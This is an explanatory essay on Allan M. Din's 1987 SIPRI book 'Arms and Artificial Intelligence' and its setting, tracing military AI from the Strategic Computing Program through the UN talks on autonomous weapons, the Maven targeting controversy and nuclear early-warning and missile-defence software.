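# Allan M. Din's "Arms and Artificial Intelligence" (1987) and the Debate on Autonomous Weapons

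## The 1987 book, its setting and its reception

*Arms and Artificial Intelligence* (1987) is a collection of twelve chapters on how advanced computing, especially artificial intelligence (AI), might affect weapons, nuclear strategy and arms control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published the 229-page book with Oxford University Press. The physicist Allan M. Din edited it and wrote the first and last chapters. SIPRI presented it as the first attempt at a broad overview of machine intelligence in the context of international security. It came out 27 years before governments began UN talks on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

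SIPRI is an independent institute that studies conflict, armaments and disarmament. Sweden set it up in 1966 to commemorate 150 years of unbroken peace. In 1987, the year Din's book appeared, SIPRI's yearbook listed the Swedish Parliament as its main funder (SIPRI 1987). The governing board then had members from both West and East Germany.

Din, born in 1945, came to the subject from theoretical physics. An A. M. Din, in all likelihood the same man, co-wrote papers on quantum field theory between 1979 and 1981; *General classical solutions in the noncommutative CP^(N-1) model*, a later physics paper, cites four of them. In *Stopping the Arms Race in Outer Space* (1983), Din, then at the University of Lausanne's Institute of Theoretical Physics, warned that weapons based in space would make nuclear war more likely, whether by accident or by intent, and that existing treaties offered less and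 less protection. The bibliography on the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO)'s *Allan M. Din* page lists a 1987 article on nuclear test bans. By then he was a senior research fellow at SIPRI and had already written about military computing in "Strategic Computing: New Risks and Vulnerabilities", a short article in SIPRI's anniversary collection *Arms and Disarmament* (1986).

### What AI meant in 1987

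The AI that companies and armed forces were buying in the mid-1980s consisted largely of expert systems. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from if-then rules, which programmers write after questioning specialists. A hypothetical rule for air defence is "if a radar contact is approaching faster than 600 metres per second and does not answer an identification signal, then treat it as a possible missile".

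The program stores such rules and a list of facts about the situation. It looks for a rule whose conditions match the facts, adds the rule's conclusion to the list, and looks again, so one conclusion can lead to another. A user who doubts the answer can ask for the chain of rules that led to it. The weakness is in writing the rules, because specialists forget cases or cannot put their judgement into words. In a situation that nobody foresaw, the program has either no rule or the wrong one.

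In machine learning, the approach behind AI's advance since about 2010, engineers instead collect thousands of radar tracks labelled with the right answer, and a procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers fit. Nobody writes the rule about speed and identification signals, and nobody can simply read it off afterwards. The program may handle cases that no specialist described, provided they resemble its data, but it offers no chain of reasons to inspect. The 1980s fear of the unforeseen case therefore still applies to present systems, while the hope that an officer could check the machine's reasoning line by line mostly does not.

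According to a Good Science Project history of military computing in the 1980s, AI purists found expert systems less exciting than more general systems, but expert systems made money, and people today would simply call them software.

### The Strategic Computing Program

The US armed forces had paid for most American AI research since the late 1950s. According to *Computing, research, and war*, an article by computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, they began tying that research to specific objectives and products only in the 1980s. They did this through the Strategic Computing Program, a $600 million effort that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 1983.

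The two founders of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative disagreed about its purpose. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to build up a broad base of chips, machines and software and let uses emerge. He thought it rather futile to name the uses in advance. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, did not believe that Washington would pay for a "technology base". Cooper won, and had a colleague, Clinton Kelly, outline three demonstration projects, one for each service: a driverless land vehicle for the army, a pilot's assistant for the air force and a battle management system for the navy.

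The Pilot's Associate, an assistant for pilots, gives the best view of how such a project went. Early studies divided the job among five expert systems, for mission planning, aircraft status, situation assessment, tactics, and communication with the pilot. Software work began in 1986. Lockheed received $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million, and both agreed to pay half of the development costs, hoping for an advantage in bidding for the next fighter. In March 1988 Lockheed ran its version in a cockpit simulator. The program dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan when circumstances changed, advised on evasive action and released flares, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The Good Science Project does not count this as a failure, since the planners expected hardware to catch up by the early 1990s, and on the whole it did. After this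 demonstration the air force hoped to have a system flying within three years, and a second success in November 1989 took the project into further development. By about 1991 it was clear that the system would never be finished.

The land vehicle, built by Martin Marietta, followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace in 1985 and reached roughly 20 kilometres an hour two years later. This was progress in machine vision, but the vehicle was still far from the scout DARPA had led its funders to expect, which could cross a minefield. In their history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman title one section of their chapter on the vehicle "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". Naval battle management came closest to daily use. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii tried out expert systems that tracked which ships were fit for which task and proposed replacements. By 1986 a program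 that accepted requests in ordinary English, with a vocabulary of about 4,500 words, was ready for testing there.

None of this produced the machine intelligence originally planned, and the programme faded without a formal verdict. Turnover among its leaders was part of the reason. The chronology in Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) shows that Cooper left in July 1985 and Kahn two months later, barely two years after the start. Five more directors, one of them acting, had served and left by June 1991. The technology also disappointed. DARPA had hoped for a generic expert system, a reasoning engine to which developers could add the rules of any subject, and Roland and Shiman's chapter on that search includes a section called "The Failure to Connect". Meanwhile, DARPA shifted its money and attention towards supercomputing. Roland and Shiman found that even the programme's veterans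 disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. DARPA commissioned their history but then withdrew its support, and they never got full access to the agency's records, so some of the story may still be missing.

Din's contributors wrote before most of this happened. The programme was four years old, the pilot's assistant had not yet had its first full demonstration, and sceptics could not yet cite the outcome as evidence.

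The other large project in the background was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a computer-directed shield against nuclear missiles. It followed President Reagan's 1983 call for a means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The United States never built the shield, but in 1987 it was the most prominent planned system in which computers would have to find and destroy targets almost instantly, with little human involvement.

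### The twelve chapters

The book has thirteen contributors besides Din, and SIPRI says its experts came from six countries. It is divided into four parts, the first of which contains only Din's overview of the prospects for AI in weapons and arms control.

Part II is a primer for readers from outside computing. Robert Dale wrote the introduction to AI, Lennart E. Fahlén a chapter on the hardware that AI requires, and Alex M. Andrew a comparison of human and machine intelligence in the context of conflict. Hardware was a more serious constraint then than it may now seem. The Pilot's Associate, for example, needed six times the speed it had.

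Part III deals with armed forces and strategy. S. Ingvar Åkersten writes about the Strategic Computing Program. Randolph Nikutta discusses the "automated tactical battlefield", where sensors, computers and weapons take over part of the work of finding and striking targets in conventional war. Of all the chapters, his is the closest to the later debate over autonomous weapons. Herbert Lin covers software and systems issues in strategic defence, which many computer scientists thought would make SDI fail. The part ends with a chapter on AI and disarmament by Gennady B. Kochetkov, Vladimir P. Averchev and Viktor M. Sergeev.

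These three wrote from the Soviet side, which was unusual for a Western book on military computing. Their government had a strong interest in the subject. Mikhail Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to eliminate nuclear arms by the year 2000 depended on a ban on developing, testing or deploying strategic defences, according to a survey of nuclear forces by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues, including Din. Moscow thus wanted to stop the project that gave American military AI much of its prominence. The chapter does not necessarily share that position. Its title pairs AI with disarmament, which could mean AI as an obstacle, as a tool, or as both.

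Part IV is about arms control. Torleiv Orhaug wrote about using computers for monitoring and verification, which means checking whether states keep to an arms control agreement. Paul K. Davis covered the use of "knowledge-based simulation", a kind of war game in which written rules replace some of the decision makers, to study nuclear strategy. Steven J. Brams and Marc Kilgour used game theory to analyze verification and stability, with the mathematics in an appendix. Din's closing chapter presents ARMCO-1, an expert system for nuclear arms control.

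A third of the chapters treat computers as an aid to arms control, which sets the book apart from most of what critics of military AI were writing at the time. The obvious comparison is *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, which David Bellin and Gary Chapman edited in the United States, also in 1987. Both books have a chapter on the Strategic Computing Program. Jon Jacky, who wrote the American one and has since republished it, introduces it in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* as part of a case against military AI. He says it traces how a "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research became militant and politicized" and criticizes computer scientists for their "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections" on the programme's behalf. The American book's subtitle questions whether the machines will work, whereas SIPRI advertised Din's book as an analysis of both the "dangers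 and promises" of its subject.

*Computers in Battle* came out the same year, which makes SIPRI's claim to have produced the first broad overview doubtful for a book on computers and weapons. The claim is easier to accept for a book that also covered nuclear strategy and verification and had authors from both sides of the Cold War.

### Reviews and later citations

The book received some attention in both of the fields it touched on. *Knowledge-Based Systems*, a journal for people who build such programs, published a notice in 1988. *Millennium*, a journal of international relations, published a three-page *Book Review* (1989).

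A third reaction came from Richard Ennals, a British AI researcher who had published *Star Wars: A Question of Initiative* in 1986, during the British quarrel over whether scientists should accept SDI money. In a 1989 review of another author's book on professional ethics, Ennals called his own 1986 book "polemical and partisan" and remarked in passing that Din's collection "focused on technical issues". This suggests that an engaged reader saw the volume as a work of reference on a matter about which others were taking sides, though Ennals did not judge the quality of the chapters. The list of chapters mostly supports his description, although the ones on disarmament and on the automated battlefield can hardly have been technical throughout.

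The book's later history is harder to establish. SIPRI's own list of publications on autonomous weapons begins with Din's volume. The next entry dates from November 2015, and eleven more follow, up to September 2025. The 28-year gap reflects the subject as well as the book, since there was little demand for such studies between the fading of Strategic Computing and the start of the UN talks. In 2019 the institute began a new series on nuclear weapons and AI, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, and Boulanin (2019) edited the first volume.

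The book appears in catalogues, but there is less evidence that anyone used it. Matthijs Maas's 2019 article on arms control for military AI is a likely place to find a citation, because it draws lessons from nuclear weapons for AI, a subject close to Din's. Its 99 references include a 2017 SIPRI report on autonomy in weapons, but neither Din's collection nor *Computers in Battle*. Most of them date from after 2010, and the older ones are mainly about nuclear weapons and accidents. Maas left out the 1980s literature on military AI in general, so we can infer little about Din's book in particular from its absence.

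Citation searches are limited, partly because indexes cover books of the 1980s, and the reference lists inside them, much less well than they cover recent journal articles. References to the book can also turn up under either 1987 or 1988, because the US trade record has Din (1988), *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, with publication in February of that year. Later writers often cite a chapter in an edited volume under its author's name, or cite a journal article in which the author made the same argument. A reader who learned about verification games from Brams and Kilgour, or about simulated nuclear crises from Davis, could have cited them without mentioning Din.

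The evidence is consistent with the book having had little influence, but does not prove it. A firmer finding would require counting citations to each chapter and comparing the chapters with what their authors published elsewhere in those years. Without that work, a resemblance between a 1987 chapter and a later debate shows only that the subject came up early, not that later writers got it from Din's book.

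## Autonomous weapons, human control and the UN talks

It is hard to establish what Randolph Nikutta concluded about the automated battlefield, or what Alex M. Andrew concluded about human and machine intelligence in conflict. SIPRI's description of the volume mentions an analysis of computers in military decision-making but does not summarise either chapter. The trade record for Din's book lists the automated tactical battlefield, along with SDI and verification, among the projects in which AI was becoming a potential element. These descriptions are not enough to attribute to either writer a view on whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

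The idea of an automated battlefield predated the book. In 1969 General William Westmoreland, then the US Army's chief of staff, predicted that data links, computers and automated fire control would let an army find and target an enemy almost at once. By 1987, when the book appeared, a few weapons could already find and target an enemy without human help, though hardly anyone would have called them intelligent.

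### Which weapons are autonomous

Specialists distinguish three roles for people once a weapon is active. A human "in the loop" must approve an attack after the machine finds a target. A human "on the loop" supervises the machine and can stop an attack by vetoing it in time. A human "out of the loop" takes no part. A weapon under a veto still counts as autonomous, because it attacks if the supervisor does nothing.

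Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty. Their most detailed attempt at a definition is in *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The definition covers any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand. The definition is provisional and does not mention AI.

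A ship's air-defence gun such as the American Phalanx, in service since 1980, meets the draft's definition. The gun's radar detects an incoming missile, its computer assesses the threat, and it fires while the crew watches, ready to stop it. It would meet the definition even if the crew switched it to manual, because the definition depends on what a system *can* do. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, prefers to call such guns automatic. They stand on ships or trailers, shoot at objects and repeat preset actions in a fairly orderly setting, whereas an autonomous weapon would move in the open and attack a variety of targets. Sauer concedes that the line is artificial, because autonomy is a matter of degree. The draft could accommodate this distinction, since it lets states exclude certain types of system later.

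A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it. A munition that can only send pictures to an operator and wait for approval is not autonomous. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar stations, is autonomous because it chooses its target using its own sensors, even though people chose the area and the kind of target. Without the clause about parameters, a state could argue that whoever entered "radar stations" had already identified the target. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair of the talks added the clause to address concerns that the word "identify" would narrow the definition.

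A program that recommends targets falls outside the definition because a person orders the attack, even if the program searches thousands of images and ranks what it finds. The same software would fall inside the definition if it were connected directly to a launcher, even if the two were in different places. An earlier draft spoke only of an "integrated combination", and Article 36 (2025), a briefing by a British campaign group, warned that this could imply a single physical unit. Adding the word "functionally" deals with that problem. A larger problem remains, which is that software can shape nearly every choice in a bombing campaign without being part of an autonomous weapon. The definition also covers landmines that contain no computer, as Article 36 (2024) noted in response to a draft that would have excluded mines.

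Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) spent a year examining how much autonomy was already in use or in development for SIPRI's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. They catalogued military research projects in the ten largest arms-producing countries and China, built a dataset of weapons and unarmed military robots, and interviewed specialists. They did not aim for a complete dataset, and they acknowledge that their list of guided munitions is an unrepresentative sample, so any totals are minimums and the data are a poor guide to proportions.

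The weapons they found that could attack on their own were air defences, systems that protect vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets, robotic sentry guns, some guided munitions and loitering weapons. Most were defensive. They worked under human supervision, and their users meant them to fire alone only when people would be too slow. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to find and attack targets by themselves. Automatic target recognition had existed since the 1970s, but its performance still deteriorated rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Machine learning in weapons was experimental.

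Boulanin and Verbruggen concluded that diplomats should stop debating "full" autonomy and study how autonomy changes human control. Their findings support this advice, since weapons that select and attack targets had existed for decades, with no clear threshold between old and new. But their account of offensive weapons is now dated. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists were saying by November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones, though not yet widely.

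### The case for meaningful human control

Campaigners needed a way to object to some of these weapons without objecting to every automatic gun. Sauer credits Article 36 with introducing the concept of "meaningful human control" at the end of 2013. It requires people to have enough understanding, time and power in each use of force to be responsible for it. An operator must know enough about the target, have sufficient control over the weapon and be able to assess its effects, so pressing a button whenever a machine prompts for it would not qualify. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy had already set a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Sauer objects that officials might one day decide that the appropriate level is none.

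One argument for human control comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These judgements depend on the particular situation, and a person must make them if software cannot.

The legal argument assumes that software cannot follow the laws of war, which is doubtful. Machines do not panic or take revenge, and they have no life to protect, so they could hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Some supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to tell civilians from fighters better than people do. Sauer replied in 2016 that a weapon unable to follow the law will not make war more humane, but his doubt concerned the "foreseeable future", and image recognition has improved greatly since. Weighing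 lives against military advantage is harder to automate because there is no agreed measure for it. A commander could sometimes do the weighing in advance, however, for example by sending a weapon against warships in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships. The legal argument therefore makes a better case for limiting where such weapons may operate and what they may attack than for banning them completely.

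Autonomous weapons also make it hard to assign responsibility. Somebody should answer for an unlawful killing, but a court-martial cannot try a machine. If a weapon does what neither its commander nor its programmers could foresee, punishing any of them seems unfair. States can still adopt a rule that assigns responsibility. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states and individuals remain responsible at all times, since they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. But such a rule does not give the people held responsible any influence over what happened.

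Human approval may not establish responsibility for an attack, which is a problem for those who want a person in the loop. An officer who has a few seconds to decide and sees only what the software displays will be blamed for a decision that was hardly the officer's own. The draft asks states to reduce "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own doubts. If responsibility is the reason for human control, approval of each attack is worth little unless the person giving it could realistically have refused.

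According to the argument from dignity, letting an algorithm decide to kill a human being is wrong in itself, because the algorithm has no moral understanding of what it does. This objection applies even if the target is lawful and the aim perfect, so better engineering cannot resolve it. Critics can reply that an artillery shell has no moral understanding either, and that if machines did kill fewer civilians, respecting the principle would lead to more civilian deaths. Neither reply will persuade someone who thinks the wrong lies in how the decision is made.

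The dignity argument at least applies to a recognisable class of weapons, those aimed at people, and gives no reason to object to a gun that shoots at missiles. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban weapons that target people. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), he would also prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

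### Maven and the Minab school

The worry that people would approve strikes in name only became concrete in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

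A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer to decide on each one. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The rate is a reason to ask how carefully people checked, but it does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

US officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The explanations have different implications for human control. Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington blamed on faulty maps and databases. If officers ignored warnings about the school, people had a chance to intervene and did not take it. Over-reliance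 on AI would be the failure that critics of nominal approval describe. All three may have happened together, for instance if a reviewer trusted an old database entry because it arrived through a modern system.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

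Neither reply settles the question of control. Software can work as designed and still lead its users to check too little, and a human can make the final decision without the information to make it well. An inquiry would need to establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target, how old the images were, and what the reviewer saw and for how long. If a person did approve the strike, Maven was not acting as an autonomous weapon under the draft UN definition, and a treaty limited to such weapons would not have applied.

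### The talks in Geneva

The CCW restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They still agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons in advance. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on the convention and concluded treaties outside it in 1997 and 2008.

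Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the parties agreed in 2013 to convene informal meetings of experts on LAWS. Three meetings followed between 2014 and 2016, and the formal expert group began work in 2017. In 2016 Sauer thought a ban was possible, partly because no government was openly promoting the weapons. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles are not binding and do not specify how much human control is enough.

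In 2023 the parties gave the group the firmer task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which put off the question of whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair then produced successive versions of the rolling text. The version of December 2025 has two tiers. The first prohibits the use of LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with humanitarian law, and of those whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The second calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all other LAWS. States should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate a weapon in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during use.

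Using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal, so much of the first tier repeats existing law and the dispute is mainly over the second tier. Human Rights Watch, a leading member of the campaign for a treaty, said in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that it did not mind which term for human control states chose. It objected that the draft nowhere bans weapons that inherently lack such control. It also wanted to restore a deleted passage requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use.

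The text became weaker at the group's final session in September 2026. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relayed a Washington Post investigation of the last day. In a closed meeting, American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, pushed through deletions so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up. They removed requirements that systems operate predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. The target review requirement is the closest to the questions about Minab. Several deleted passages resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which President Trump had ordered officials to update in June.

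Even so, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the remaining text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier.

Governments came to the Review Conference of 16–21 November with incompatible aims, some of which The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) described. Most of the 128 parties wanted binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group and proposed negotiating a treaty within one year, while the conference chair suggested two. The United States, Russia and Israel held that existing humanitarian law was sufficient, but the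 Red Cross disagreed. The United States offered five years of talks on a non-binding agreement. Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations that would leave the legal status open. China has held a separate position since 2018, when it backed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that few would meet the definition.

Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. The CCW has fewer parties than that, so the count must include states outside the convention. Midway through the conference, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98. Either figure is a large majority, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough to decide the matter.

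Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the bargaining over a few key words from the perspective of the treaty's supporters. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the majority had accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" instead. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both, and by half past three they had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

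Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. The work is to continue until 2028 and may still produce a binding protocol. But the states that blocked a negotiating mandate can also block the protocol, and the outcome gives them no new reason to agree. Løvold concludes that serious governments must now go elsewhere. A treaty outside the CCW could follow the example of the mine ban and set a standard quickly, though it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

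### What the 1987 authors could have foreseen

Din's contributors could have anticipated the technical side of this debate. By 1987 the Phalanx was in service, target recognition was more than a decade old, and rule-based programs were known to handle unforeseen situations poorly. A writer on the automated battlefield could have seen that the speed of combat would push people from approving attacks towards supervising them, and a writer comparing human and machine intelligence could naturally have asked what the machine would miss.

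Much of the law also existed by 1987. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions had set out the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and to take precautions in attack. Its Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name, requires states to review new weapons. The CCW had been in force since December 1983. An author in 1987 could have considered the technology alongside these rules and asked whether a machine can comply with them.

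Other people developed the concept of meaningful human control later. It combined those legal duties with a political demand, and the groups that promoted it had the mine and cluster munition treaties as models. Some of the detailed requirements also reflect later technology. Few people in 1987 had reason to demand a treaty clause on explainability, because an expert system could display the rules behind its advice. There was also little need for a clause against weapons that rewrite their missions by learning in use, because hardly any working system did this. Nikutta and Andrew may have discussed responsibility or the law in their chapters, but the titles do not indicate this, and the campaign's own vocabulary dates from 2013.

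## Computers, nuclear stability and SIPRI's later studies

The chapters on nuclear weapons in Din's book are part of a long debate about strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race.

### Warning time and false alarms

Stability depends mostly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If both sides are sure that enough of their missiles would survive, neither gains much by striking first, and a leader who hears of an attack can wait before responding. Boulanin's 2019 volume for SIPRI defines stability as a condition in which countries are confident that no rival could undermine their deterrent, whether by nuclear, conventional or cyber means. By that definition, a state that doubts its deterrent can feel insecure even if all its missiles are intact.

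A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from near the coast. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground may plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. Its sensors and computers then have to determine correctly, within minutes, whether an attack is under way.

Warning systems will usually be wrong when they report an attack, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that a system never misses a real attack and raises one false alarm every ten years, and that the yearly chance of a real attack is one in a thousand. These figures are invented to illustrate the difficulty. Over a thousand years the system would report about a hundred false attacks and one real one. A system with a tenth as many false alarms would still report ten false attacks for each real one. The officer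 on duty needs other evidence, such as a reading from a different type of sensor or some reason to expect war that day, and gathering it takes time.

At about half past midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, a Soviet satellite system that looked for the hot plumes of missiles, reported five missiles coming from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had very little time to interpret the display and report to his superiors. Two chapters in Boulanin's volume give different explanations of why he reported a false alarm. Petr Topychkanov writes that Petrov's team could not tell for certain whether the alarm was false, and that Petrov acted on instinct. John Borrie writes that Petrov saw no sense in an American attack with only five missiles, given the massive retaliation it would provoke. The satellites had detected a reflection off clouds.

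Popular accounts may give Petrov too much credit for preventing a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and Oko was one of several sources of warning. None of the others confirmed the attack, and his superiors might have discovered this. But Soviet doctrine was to launch on warning, and if Petrov had confirmed the attack, they would have had a few minutes to find out that it was false.

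American systems failed too. In November 1979 a training tape loaded by mistake fed a simulated attack into the warning computers. Operators found the error by checking the radars separately. In June 1980, by Borrie's account, commanders told the president's national security adviser that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then raised the number to 2,200. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar had caused the false alarm. Both incidents were public by 1987, so Din's contributors could have discussed them, but Petrov's story came out only in the 1990s.

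### Lin and the software of missile defence

In December 1985, before contributing to the 1987 book, Herbert Lin argued in *Scientific American* that software was a fundamental obstacle to SDI, Reagan's planned missile shield.

The shield's computers would have had to detect launches, track thousands of warheads among decoys, assign a weapon to each and check whether it had hit, all in under half an hour. Official estimates of the software's size ran to about ten million lines of code. Programs that large always contain mistakes, many of which appear only in use, under conditions the designers did not foresee. Programmers fix these mistakes over years of use, but a missile shield's first full trial would be a nuclear war, in which it would have to work at once.

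Engineers could have simulated an attack, but the simulation would have relied on their guesses about Soviet decoys and tactics and about how nuclear explosions affect sensors. The Soviet Union would have looked for whatever the engineers had left out. Proving mathematically that a program meets its specification can eliminate many coding mistakes, but it does not help if the specification is based on wrong assumptions about the enemy.

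SDI's defenders replied that critics were imagining the wrong kind of system. In December 1985 the Eastport Study Group, a panel advising the SDI office, agreed that the contractors' early designs depended too much on central control. It recommended many battle stations that would act largely on their own and exchange little information. Engineers could test one station thoroughly, and a station that failed would let some missiles through without disabling the other stations. Other defenders pointed to the telephone network, a large distributed system that kept working despite errors.

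This reply assumes that the parts fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption, using a simplified missile-defence problem. Separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Individual versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent failures would have coincided, because different people found the same cases difficult. Battle stations running identical software would be even more likely to fail together. The telephone network itself failed this way in January 1990, when one flaw, present in all 114 of AT&T's long-distance switching centres, made them repeatedly disable one another for nine hours.

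The decentralised design was probably the better one, but whether it was good enough depended on what the shield was for. A defence that stopped half the warheads might be enough to make an attacker unsure of destroying particular targets. But if thousands of warheads were fired at cities, a defence that stopped 95 per cent of them would still let hundreds through. Lin's argument is much stronger against the aim of protecting cities, which was the one Reagan had announced.

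An imperfect missile shield could also damage stability. One able to stop 1,000 warheads would be of little use against a first strike with 5,000, but it could stop most of the warheads a country could fire back after its forces had been hit. Soviet leaders feared this, and Borrie links the fear to Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union brought into service in 1985. If its sensors indicated a nuclear explosion and it lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a bunker. Its supporters thought it made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation would not have to act on a doubtful warning.

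The history is more complicated than Borrie's account suggests. Topychkanov, who calls the system Perimetr, dates the decision to develop it to 1974, nine years before Reagan's speech, so SDI can at most have added to an existing motive. Boulanin's volume also contains conflicting accounts of how automated the system was. Page Stoutland describes launches without a human in the loop, whereas Topychkanov says that people could cancel the process at any stage, although the system could also run fully automatically. Russia took the system out of operation in 1995, and the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that it was working again.

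In 1993 the Clinton administration replaced SDI with a programme aimed mainly at shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the costs were enormous, and several of the planned weapons had not worked. The argument about software remained unsettled because nobody had built the full system and seen whether its software would fail.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield, later named Golden Dome. He put its cost at $175 billion and promised to have it working within about three years, with some interceptors in space. Computers and rocket launches have become much cheaper since the 1980s, which removes some of the old objections. But the shield does not settle the matter either, because its designers still cannot test it in a real nuclear attack.

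Smaller missile defences provide better evidence. In February 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in its clock had grown until the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. This is the sort of error that Lin had in mind. Patriot and similar systems have since shot down many missiles, so complex defensive software can work in combat. But their makers could find mistakes over decades of use, and the missiles that got through carried conventional warheads.

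### SIPRI's studies of 2019 and 2020

SIPRI returned to AI and nuclear weapons in 2018, soon after its survey of autonomy in conventional weapons. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded a two-year project centred on regional workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo. The organisers expected AI to affect nuclear relations differently in Europe and North America, in East Asia and in South Asia. At Stockholm in May 2018, participants heard panels on the technology, then analysed the risks and possible remedies in smaller groups. Many participants developed their talks into essays.

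The project produced three edited volumes and a joint report. Boulanin's volume of May 2019 gives the views of 14 experts from the Euro-Atlantic region. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume of October 2019, and Topychkanov edited the South Asian one in 2020. In June 2020 the three editors and two colleagues published the joint report. This method is good for collecting views from countries that seldom discuss nuclear forces together, but the results are weaker as evidence. Boulanin noted that contributors reached broadly the same conclusions whatever their nationality, and they may have agreed partly because they had spent two days in the same discussions.

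The Euro-Atlantic contributors worried most that armed forces would adopt AI without understanding its limits. Machine-learning systems were brittle, so they could fail badly in situations slightly different from those in their training data. They were also opaque, so engineers could not fully explain or predict their behaviour. Stoutland discussed warning radars, where machine learning might reduce false alarms by distinguishing missiles from aircraft and birds better than older programs could. But a president would then have to rely on a system that nobody could describe simply. Such a system may be less useful in a crisis than its accuracy suggests, because nobody can question it about how it reached its conclusion.

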